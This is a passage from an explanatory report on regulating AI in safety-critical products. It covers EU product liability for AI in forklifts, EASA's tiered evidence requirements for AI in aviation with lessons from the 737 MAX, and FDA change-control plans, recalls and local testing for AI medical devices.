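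A more lasting problem in the warehouse is that the Commission does not have to carry over the Act's duties for deployers. It must carry over only the rules on design, quality management, logs, post-market monitoring and incident reports, all of which fall on the manufacturer. General workplace-safety law will still require the employer to assess risks, maintain its trucks and train its drivers, but it was not written to get data about AI errors back to the developer.

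Nobody was hurt in Ståhl and Romani's near miss, so the manufacturer would have nothing to report, because the Act defines a serious incident by the harm that results. The manufacturer would have learned of the near miss through the warehouse's duty to monitor the system and inform the provider. Without that duty, the manufacturer must monitor trucks it does not operate, using data it obtains by contract or through a wireless connection to each truck. The Commission may find it hard to fill this gap in a regulation about products, so workplace law may be the better place for the duty.

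*The AI Omnibus*, a critique by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, warns that machinery law was not designed for risks such as software that sets the pace of work or monitors staff. The Act still covers some of these risks. If the forklift's software also scores its drivers, that function can count as a listed high-risk use, and the warehouse would then have a deployer's duties from December 2027.

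### Who pays when the forklift injures someone

Liability law gives manufacturers a financial reason to carry out their safety duties well. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, even if they were not careless, and explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. If the detector is defective, the forklift company and the detector's supplier can both be liable.

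An injured worker still has to prove that the truck was defective and that the defect caused the injury, which is hard when the defect lies in a neural network. Under the directive, once the worker has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the worker may only need to show that a defect was likely.

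An example with invented numbers shows how this changes a developer's calculation. Suppose an update to the detector would cost €300,000 and prevent one injury for which a court would award €1 million. If injured workers win one in five such cases, the manufacturer can expect to pay €200,000, so leaving the fault alone is cheaper. If they win half, the expected cost rises to €500,000 and the update is cheaper.

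The manufacturer also remains responsible for longer. Under the old directive, it could often escape liability by showing that the defect did not exist when it sold the product. It can no longer use that defence for defects caused by software updates under its control, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A company that monitors its trucks after sale and fixes the problems it finds is therefore in a better position than one that does not. Warnings are a poor substitute for fixing defects, because they do not make an otherwise defective product safe.

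The directive also offers some protection against the liability sink. If the detector was defective, the injured colleague can claim the full amount from the manufacturer even if the driver was looking at a phone. Only the injured person's own fault can reduce the payment. The manufacturer may then seek a contribution from others under national law.

Postponing the AI requirements weakens this a little. Until they apply, an injured worker cannot use a breach of them to establish a defect, and must rely on the Machinery Regulation's broader rules or one of the other presumptions. The directive also has little influence on the warehouse, which is liable under it only if it becomes a manufacturer, for instance by substantially modifying the truck. Otherwise, claims against the warehouse depend on each country's negligence and workplace-injury law. The Commission had proposed a separate directive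 to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

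## Aviation: evidence that grows with the authority given to the machine

Most duties in the AI Act do not apply directly to aircraft, so aviation law has to settle what evidence an AI system needs before it flies. In Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is responsible for this. It approves aircraft designs and drafts most of the detailed rules. The developer is normally a design organisation, a company EASA has approved to design aircraft or their equipment. The operator is an airline or an air traffic service.

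EASA has published a series of concept papers that are not law but show companies what to expect. Their central idea is that the more a system can do without a person, and the more harm it could cause, the more evidence it needs.

### Levels of authority and grades of harm

The second issue of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, has three levels of authority, each divided into two. EASA had added a Level 0 below them by the time it presented its approach to regulators from Asia and the Pacific (EASA, 2026).

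| Level | What the AI does | The person's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Unaffected | Analysis of sensor data that no pilot or controller sees |
| 1A | Improves the information a person receives | Full | A box around the runway on a cockpit display |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Full | A suggested radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes |
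| 2A | Carries out actions while the person can check every decision | Full | Software that sets up the aircraft for its approach |
| 2B | Makes some decisions itself, though the person can still step in at any action | Partial | A virtual co-pilot that divides up the work with the pilot by speech |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person who steps in when alerted | Limited | A fleet of drones whose operator can end a flight |
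| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody supervising | None | A drone that flies with nobody watching |

A system's level reflects the most it can do, even if it rarely does it. A landing camera that only draws a box on a display is at Level 1A, but if it also steers the autopilot, it is at least at Level 2A. A company that is unsure which level applies must assume the higher one.

Engineers have long used a separate scale to grade aircraft systems by the harm a failure could cause, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). The authority level and the harm grade together determine which of EASA's objectives apply and how thoroughly the company must meet them. A display that guides landings in fog could therefore need far more evidence than software that tunes the radio by itself, even though the radio software has more authority.

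EASA does not yet accept machine learning at grades A and B, the top of the harm scale. It will at first consider only grade C and below for models that learn from labelled examples, and only grade D for models that find patterns in unlabelled data. EASA says this is because there is little experience of such systems in service and there are no agreed ways yet to meet the hardest objectives at the top two grades.

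### A landing camera, from intended function to daily use

One of the use cases in the concept paper is a landing system from the company Daedalean, which finds the runway in camera images and marks it for the pilot. EASA used it to test whether its objectives were practical, so it is not a record of a full approval. For a company that did want approval for such a product, the work would divide roughly as follows:

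| Step | Design organisation | Airline | EASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended function | Defines the users, tasks, limits and hazards | Lends pilots to help with planning and tests | Discusses the plan early |
| Data and training | Collects and labels images; trains and tests the network | May supply recordings | Reviews the evidence |
| Explanations and human factors | Designs the display and tries it out with pilots | Trains its crews | Judges whether the pilot's role is realistic |
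| Remaining risk | Adds safeguards and sets limits on use | Keeps to the limits | Accepts or rejects what remains |
| Approval | Submits the evidence | None | Sets special conditions and decides |
| In service | Analyses performance and corrects faults | Reports problems and shares data | Oversees both and can order changes |

The design organisation first writes down who will use the camera, for what, and how much training and skill it assumes they have. It must describe what happens when the camera works and when it fails. The worst failure might be drawing a box around a taxiway instead of the runway. If that could be catastrophic, EASA would at first refuse the camera, so the organisation might limit its use to clear daylight, when the pilot can see the runway anyway.

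That limit becomes part of the operating domain, which EASA defines at two levels. The definition for the whole system might be "daylight approaches to paved runways". The definition for the neural network is more detailed, with ranges for sun angle, haze, distance and camera tilt. Some ranges depend on others, since a low sun may be tolerable in clear air but not in haze.

The training and test images have to cover this domain without gaps. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one approach that EASA suggests, which is to divide the domain into small cells and check how much data falls in each. Ten conditions with five ranges each produce 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, cells, and a million images would leave almost nine-tenths of them empty. The company can rule out impossible combinations, simulate some of the rest, or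 shrink the domain.

### Learning assurance

Aviation engineers estimate failure rates for hardware, which wears out, but usually not for software. To keep mistakes out of the code, they rely on a disciplined process of tracing it back to written requirements and measuring how much of it their tests have exercised.

This works badly for a neural network. Aircraft industry engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. A network can also match its design exactly and still misread some images.

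EASA's approach is learning assurance, which is planned work that gives enough confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model meets its requirements on new data.

Engineers usually draw development as a V. They divide requirements into parts on the way down, then test the parts and finally the whole on the way up. EASA adds a second V, which makes a W. In the first, the design organisation sets requirements for the network, prepares the data, trains the network and tests it. In the second, it moves the finished network onto the aircraft's computer and tests it again, because converting a network trained on powerful machines to run on a small cockpit computer can subtly change its output.

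EASA also asks for a measurable limit on how badly the network could do on new images. One simple limit comes from a standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality. With 95% confidence, and *n* independent test images:

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 ÷ 2n)

With 10,000 images, the added margin is 1.2 percentage points. Suppose the camera must not mark the wrong place in more than one landing in 100,000. This is about the rate that airliner rules allow for a failure with major effects, assuming one-hour flights. The company would need about 15 billion images to shrink the margin to that size. If it found no errors, it could use the formula for driverless miles and would need about 300,000 independent approaches. Frames from the same approach are not independent, so a thousand of them provide little more evidence than one.

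A second instrument makes the task much easier. If a comparison with satellite positioning catches 99% of wrong boxes, the network is allowed to be wrong once in 1,000 landings, and about 3,000 approaches without an error would be enough to show that it meets this limit. But the company must then prove the 99% figure and show that the camera and the comparison don't fail for the same reason. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA doesn't give the network an easier grade just because it is part of a larger system.

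*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone cannot meet EASA's objectives, because no finite test covers every possible input. Mathematical proof is an alternative. Researchers used a program called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Those networks take only a few numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Proof is harder for networks that process camera images, because an image contains millions of numbers and "runway" is much harder to define mathematically than "too close".

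### The pilot, the remaining risk and the years in service

Engineers and accident investigators need a detailed account of why the network drew a particular box, while a pilot 30 seconds from touchdown mainly needs to know whether to trust the box. The display could remove the box when the network is unsure, which the pilot would understand at once. The design organisation has to serve both groups, and the system must record enough data for an investigation.

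EASA warned the Asian and Pacific regulators that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The role has to be workable, with training, alerts, and a way to override the system and recover. De-skilling is a slower hazard, which Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists as part of EASA's ethics assessment. A crew that has followed the system for years may be worse at judging an approach without it, and the airline is better placed than the designer to notice.

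EASA accepts that a company may not be able to explain or test a network completely, and expects extra measures for the risk that remains. For the camera, a separate monitor could blank the display whenever conditions leave the operating domain. The flight manual could forbid night use, but that relies on the crew remembering it.

EASA then decides whether to approve the product. Existing certification rules can already accommodate Levels 1 and 2A, so EASA can handle early projects through special conditions written for an individual product. It has already used the concept papers for this purpose. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

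After approval the network stays frozen. If the airline reports that the box jumps about on wet runways, the design organisation can retrain the network, but the new version is a change to an approved design. European rules classify such changes as major or minor, and an approved design organisation can clear minor ones itself. EASA says it may need new guidance on how to classify retraining. The classification decides whether EASA looks at a retrained network before it flies.

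An air traffic service must do more than an airline. If it buys software that predicts how fast aircraft will climb, it must itself assess the safety of the changed system, including its controllers and procedures, and get the authority's approval for the whole change.

### When a tool needs qualification

Some AI tools help people design, build or maintain aircraft but are not installed on them. Under EASA's approach, such a tool may need no qualification (formal evidence that it is reliable enough for its job) if somebody fully and independently verifies everything it produces. If people rely on its output without that check, EASA wants the tool qualified to a standard that matches the risk. Engineers already apply much the same rule to conventional software tools.

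A program might look for cracks in X-ray images of engine parts. If an inspector examines every image before seeing the program's answer, a mistake by the program should do little damage. If the inspector looks only at the images the program flags, nobody checks the rest, and a part with a missed crack goes back into service. In the second case, the program needs qualification, even though a person confirms every crack it reports.

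The exemption is sensible but easy to apply too broadly. An inspector who sees the program's answer first is no longer fully independent, and one with 2,000 images to review by evening may not really check them. Relying on the exemption also removes much of the tool's benefit, because a full check takes about as long as doing the work by hand. Companies will want to drop the check as soon as the tool has a good record, but without the check, the tool needs qualification.

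### What the 737 MAX approval missed

The Boeing 737 MAX's approval depended on the same kinds of evidence, although the system that caused its two crashes had no AI. The new model's larger engines changed how it handled at steep nose-up angles, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail, and it relied on one sensor at a time. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

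Boeing relied mainly on the pilots to counter a false activation of MCAS. It assumed that they would recognise the tail's movement within about four seconds and respond with a procedure they already knew. The NTSB reviewed this assumption in 2019 and found that Boeing had moved the tail in a simulator to test pilots' reactions, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause the movement. A real failure also shook the control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the crews faced several apparent problems at once. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, with the agreement of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so most pilots had never heard of it.

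Boeing had evidence that its assumption was wrong but did not tell the FAA. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic.

Much of the review took place inside Boeing. American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. This makes sense because the manufacturer knows the design best and the FAA could never hire enough specialists to examine everything. But those employees still work for the manufacturer, and their findings may delay its schedule. During development, Boeing roughly quadrupled how far MCAS could move the tail each time it activated, and key FAA specialists did not know.

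Monitoring in service also failed. The day before the first crash, another crew on the same aircraft had the same fault and survived. Their report left out important symptoms, and the airline returned the aircraft to service. After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of the procedure. It then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. The remedy was mainly a change to the product. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once per event, and cannot overpower the pilot.

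EASA's AI guidance addresses several of these mistakes. A company has to state what it assumes about its users, plan for failures and involve pilots in testing. The guidance's weakness is that the company also proposes the level and the grade. MCAS would have looked like Level 2A, where the pilot keeps full authority, because the crew could switch it off, but in practice they had much less authority than that. An optimistic assumption about pilots can lower both the level and the grade, and so reduce the evidence that might have shown the assumption was wrong.

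Outsiders should therefore test the assumptions about people before they agree to anything else. Congress took a similar view in 2020, when it barred the FAA from delegating the review of certain critical design features until the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour. The same lesson applies in Europe, where EASA also leaves much of the detailed checking to approved design organisations.

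### The November 2025 proposal and the pilots' objections

A concept paper binds a company only if EASA writes its contents into the conditions for a particular project. General rules are still at the proposal stage. EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and would turn the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into detailed specifications for aviation.

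Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes what the proposal would require, partly in EASA's own words. Companies would have to assess the risks before applying for permission, define the operating domain and show that their data represents it. They would also have to keep training and test data separate, choose measurable performance indicators, watch for deviations in service and keep records that investigators can follow. Systems could not continue learning in operation, and EASA would at first limit how critical they may be.

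The proposal leaves many responsibilities undecided. A second proposal is meant to fit the general requirements into the existing rules for each part of aviation, such as air operations, crew licensing and air traffic management. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned to issue it in 2026. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), EASA had not yet issued it in September, nor had it published its replies to comments on the first proposal, for which the comment period closed in March. For now, airlines know much less about their future duties than manufacturers do.

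The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers. It warned against rules that could give AI even limited authority where safety is at stake, and said that systems whose workings nobody can follow are unsuitable. It also worries that a model may produce a made-up answer at the edge of its operating domain without alerting the crew.

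EASA answered part of this in its statements to the magazine, pointing to the cap on criticality, the ban on learning in operation, and requirements for explanations that let the crew understand a system's limits and step in. But it kept Level 2B, where the AI makes some decisions itself, so the disagreement about authority remains.

The pilots have a strong point about hidden limits, as the 737 MAX shows. Their demand to be the only decision-makers is harder to defend, because conventional automation already acts without the pilot's approval. Some airliners, for example, block control inputs that would stall them. The association also wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, and those standards have never required the pilot to make every decision. A better test would be whether the crew can see what the system is doing and has time to correct it.

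The association also wants companies to use data from pilots' flights only with the pilots' collective consent, and never to punish pilots. EASA emphasises data quality and bias in its statements but does not settle who controls flight data. This could become a practical obstacle, because a design organisation cannot monitor its product in service without that data, and pilots who fear punishment will report less.

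### Level 3 and the question of who is watching

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds Level 3, where the person may be far away or absent. It also covers symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge, and reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters, describes two forms of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. Like the grid engineer with the dashboard, that person will never hear about a fault the system does not detect. In delegated oversight, a separate system replaces the human monitor. It would not get bored as the safety driver in Tempe did, but it could share a blind spot with the system it monitors, for instance if both learned from the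 same recordings, so its independence would need as much evidence as its accuracy.

The essay also describes a "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally assessed the effects of a system's failure without crediting the accidents it prevents. Under the draft, a system that demonstrably makes flying safer could drop one assurance level, though never where a failure would be catastrophic. The argument for this is that strict requirements can lead to deaths by keeping a useful warning system out of the cockpit. But nobody can calculate the net benefit without knowing how often the system fails, and a lower assurance level means less evidence about its failure rate. The draft's "shadow operations", which let a system run to gather real-world data, could help provide that evidence if they come before the assurance level is lowered.

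It is also unclear who would answer for a Level 3 system's decisions. At Levels 1 and 2, EASA considers accountability unchanged because a person oversees the system. It has said that Level 3 needs separate thought, and its September paper still listed responsibility under advanced automation as a question for authorities to ask. Some existing rules would also have to change. In maintenance, a person must sign to release an aircraft to service, so software cannot make that decision alone. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and expects Level 3B approvals in 2050.

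### The American roadmap and a shared standard

The FAA's 2024 roadmap starts from individual projects, whereas EASA began with general guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the FAA applies existing rules where it can and settles new questions case by case in documents called issue papers. It prefers to start with low-risk uses, separates models that are fixed before use from those that keep learning, and warns against treating AI as a person, because designers and developers must remain accountable. In an early case, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to suggest cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show that this grade D function met the rules. This approach gets products approved sooner but gives later applicants less idea of what to expect.

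Both authorities are involved in a joint standard for machine learning that an industry committee has been working on for years. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies behind it, limited the draft to grade C and below and to models that learn before they enter service. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that the standard was still a draft in October, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The FAA has objected that the draft concentrates on how companies develop a model and does not adequately cover how the finished model performs. The criticism is fair, but a sound development process may be better evidence about rare failures, because no test is long enough to find them.

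Bezzecchi and colleagues also want the FAA and EASA to accept each other's findings on AI, so that companies do not have to prove everything twice. This would save their employers money, and a second review may add little for a tool that suggests altitudes. But EASA relied largely on the FAA's work when it first accepted the 737 MAX, and carried out its own review only after the crashes. A common standard would let a company prepare its evidence once while both authorities still examined the parts that matter most, including the company's assumptions about pilots.

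## Medical devices in the United States: approving future changes in advance

In European aviation, retraining a neural network changes an approved design, and someone has to decide each time whether the regulator should review the change before it is used in flight. Under American medical device law, a manufacturer can instead ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve certain future changes, and the tests each must pass, when it approves the product. The manufacturer is the developer, and the operator is usually a hospital.

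### How an AI device reaches the market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them for radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most of the AI devices are in the middle risk class and went through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on sale. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through the De Novo procedure. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

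The FDA requires much less evidence for a device under the 510(k) procedure than for a new drug. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* explains that most AI devices need no testing on patients, and that a manufacturer can cite an older product with no AI in it for comparison. This is less alarming for software that reads images, because the manufacturer can test it on thousands of stored scans with known diagnoses. But these tests cannot measure how a busy radiologist will respond to the software's suggestions.

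The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. That works for a hip implant, but an AI model may need retraining when hospitals buy new scanners or when the manufacturer finds that the model performs poorly for a group of patients. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. The wait and the cost give the manufacturer a reason to put off improvements, even when it knows about a weakness.

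### What a change plan contains

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan". The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what an AI developer should include in one, and the FDA reissued it in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but a plan has no effect until the FDA has authorised it as part of the device. British regulators have worked with the FDA on shared principles for these plans.

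A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists each change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. It also states how often the device will be updated, whether software will make the updates automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

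The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The manufacturer has to set the pass mark in advance and keep the test data separate from the training data, generally by taking them from different hospitals. If the new version fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the cause, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the change.

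The protocol should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original prevents a slow decline. If the only rule were that each version could be at most two percentage points worse than the last, five updates could all pass and the fifth could still be ten points worse than the original.

The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change alone, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. For example, retraining a model for a new scanner and retraining it for younger patients might each be harmless, but doing both might make it perform worse for older patients on the old scanner.

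The manufacturer then runs the tests itself, and the FDA does not examine the results before each release. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, its product is generally illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it. The law also limits how far unreviewed changes can spread. If a competitor claims that its product is equivalent to a device with a plan, it must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one changed later under the plan.

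### A new X-ray machine and a new diagnosis

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The manufacturer has tested it on specific X-ray machines. Under its plan, the manufacturer may retrain the software to catch more misplaced tubes and extend it to other X-ray machines.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plan lets the manufacturer add a machine only if it is 95% confident that the software finds more than 85% of misplaced tubes on that machine's images. The manufacturer retrains the model and tests it on 200 new cases, and the model finds 184 of them, or 92%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 95%, so the software passes. If the manufacturer had only 40 cases and the software found 37, the rate would be slightly higher, but the interval would start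 at about 80% and the software would fail. The manufacturer would also need to check for false alarms and retest the software on images from the old machines, in case retraining made it worse on them.

| Change to the feeding-tube software | What the manufacturer may do |
|---|---|
| Retrain on more images and meet the pass mark | Release it under the plan |
| Add a type of X-ray machine covered by the plan and meet the pass mark | Release it under the plan |
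| Add the machine but miss the pass mark | Keep the old version |
| Make a planned change but use a different method to decide the right answers | Send the FDA a new submission |
| Train the software to find collapsed lungs as well | Send the FDA a new submission |

In the FDA's example, the collapsed-lung detector is as accurate as the feeding-tube detector but still needs a new submission. The plan did not cover collapsed lungs, so the FDA has not considered how dangerous a missed case would be, or whether radiologists would leave an unflagged image until later.

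Manufacturers have begun to use these plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on patients who were not in its training data, and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups.

A plan covers only changes the manufacturer makes. After a scanner upgrade like the one in breast screening, the manufacturer cannot retrain under its plan until it learns that the images have changed.

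### Few devices have a plan

Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports on a study by Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues. Of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had a change plan. The researchers found a list of modifications in 90% of the plans, a protocol in 83%, arrangements for notifying users in 74% and an impact assessment in 72%. All four elements appeared in 72%.

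An element that the researchers found missing may still be in the plan itself. They worked from FDA databases, and a device's public summary can leave out trade secrets that the FDA has seen. Hospitals cannot read the omitted parts either, so the effect on them is similar to that of a gap in the plan.

The study describes how common and complete the plans are, but it did not compare recalls, injuries or accuracy between devices with and without plans, so it does not show whether plans make devices safer. Such a comparison would not yet reveal much, because at a recall rate of about 5%, 43 devices would have only about two recalls. Companies that write plans may also already be more careful than others.

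Dabek and colleagues call the low number a possible missed opportunity to improve devices. That is plausible, but the number may also be low because manufacturers rarely retrain their models, or prefer to send a new submission when they do. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans in 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. If both counts were right, only 15 plans would date from 2023 and 2025 combined, so the researchers probably defined their samples differently, but most devices lack a plan in both counts.

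### Recalls and clinical testing

A recall can mean a repair or a software correction as well as a withdrawal from sale. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

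The researchers found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for company type, clearance year and medical specialty. "Validation" here includes tests on stored patient data. Among recalled devices, those tested on stored data averaged 1.9 recalls and those tested in prospective trials averaged 2.0. The study therefore supports requiring some clinical testing, but gives little reason to think that a trial prevents more recalls than a good test on stored data.

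In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices from authorisation until August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them in that time. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% for those without one, and 7.2% for those where this information was missing.

Those raw rates probably exaggerate the benefit of testing. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of standalone software, and equipment can fail in ways that no test of its AI would reveal. Ren and colleagues used a statistical model to account for such differences. They estimated that a typical device with no reported safety problems had a one-year recall risk of 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. They also estimated a 39% higher recall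 rate for devices with missing study information, but the 95% interval ran from a 16% reduction to more than a threefold increase.

The model may also underestimate the benefit of clinical testing. It adjusts for earlier safety notices and problem reports, which often lead to recalls. If testing prevents those problems, the adjustment removes part of its effect from the estimate.

AI devices do not seem to be recalled more often overall than other devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.8% of AI devices cleared by July 2023 had been recalled, a lower rate than for other 510(k) devices. But recalls happen only after somebody notices a fault, and an AI model's mistakes can be harder to notice than a broken part.

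These studies moderately support requiring clinical testing before clearance. Lee and colleagues also suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. This would suit AI devices well because many of their recalls come early and patients would not have to wait for a long trial.

### What injury reports miss

Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports made between 2010 and 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home blood-glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. These two products are not necessarily the most dangerous, because nobody knows how often people used each device, and their makers may report more diligently.

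None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not state whether a health professional had made the report. The system recorded two deaths, but both reports described the death as unrelated to the device.

Babic and colleagues argue that the form is unsuited to AI. It covers malfunctions, but a model that misses more tumours in one group of patients may be running exactly as its developer built it. Each report describes one event, while this kind of fault shows up only when somebody compares results across many patients.

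The TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations, illustrates how hard the reports are to interpret. Before its maker added AI in 2021, the device had been on sale for about three years, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Reuters found that by November 2025 the FDA had received at least 100 more reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to those reports, at least 10 people had been injured.

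This is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the AI caused the injuries. The reports are unconfirmed, and surgeons may have used the system far more often after 2021. Two patients who had strokes are suing. The company that now owns TruDi says no credible evidence connects the AI to any injury.

### Local testing and the Epic sepsis model

Device law puts most duties on the manufacturer. Hospitals must report certain injuries. A 2024 federal civil-rights rule also required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by patient-care decision tools. Neither requirement creates a general duty to measure a model's accuracy on the hospital's own patients. State law, accreditors and purchase contracts can require more, and a hospital that ignored signs of a failing model could face a negligence claim.

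The best-known example in support of local testing is a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, offered it to hospitals as part of its software. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's patients. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that the model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, far below its advertised performance. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, it missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

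The news site STAT reported that Epic revised the model in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before use. The 2021 score is therefore weak evidence of how well the current version works.

Local testing also seems to have become more common. MedTech Dive reported that about 65% of hospitals in a 2023 national survey used predictive models connected to their health records. Of those, 61% had tested accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had tested for bias. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), gives figures for 2024. According to Healthcare Dive's summary, 82% of the hospitals that used predictive AI had evaluated accuracy, 74% had checked for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored models after introducing them.

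Some of that rise may come from different ways of counting. The survey asks hospitals what share of their models they have tested, and researchers can count hospitals that tested any of them or only those that tested most. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, for instance, used the stricter definition. The hospitals also reported on their own testing, and 51% responded in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR integrated predictive AI spikes*. Hospitals with good testing programmes may be more willing to answer.

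"Tested" can mean anything from a careful study to a quick check. The predictive models also include billing and scheduling tools, which are not medical devices. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* found in a 2025 survey that hospitals now use generative AI more widely than predictive AI, so high testing rates for predictive models cover a shrinking share of the AI hospitals use.

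Testing also has to continue after purchase. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* describes how a hospital can handle an update. Staff read the list of changes, test the new version locally, and watch it closely with a few users before extending it to everyone. They also decide in advance what would make them return to the old version.

Hospitals can test an update only if they know about it. Of the change plans that said how users would be notified, 70% used revised labelling or instructions and 30% used direct correspondence, according to Eglovitch. A hospital could easily overlook a revised manual. Small hospitals may also have nobody who can run the tests, and the 2023 survey found much less local evaluation among rural hospitals and those serving poorer areas.

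### Software that the FDA does not review

The FDA has no authority over software that falls outside the legal definition of a device. In 2016 Congress excluded from that definition some software that helps health professionals make decisions. The exclusion applies only if the professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. Software that analyses medical images is not excluded, so the mammography and feeding-tube products remain devices.

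The FDA relaxed its approach to this exclusion in guidance revised in January 2026. Under its 2022 guidance, software generally had to offer a list of options to qualify, and giving a single recommendation could make it a device. The FDA now generally does not enforce device requirements against software that gives one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In *AI as health care*, Scott, Prebula and Kontos present this change as part of a wider effort to get low-risk tools to clinicians sooner.

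Suppose a program recommends a blood thinner and shows the patient's heart rhythm, age, kidney function and the guideline it used. A doctor with a few minutes can check whether the recommendation follows from this information. If the program did not account for a recent bleed, the doctor may well notice.

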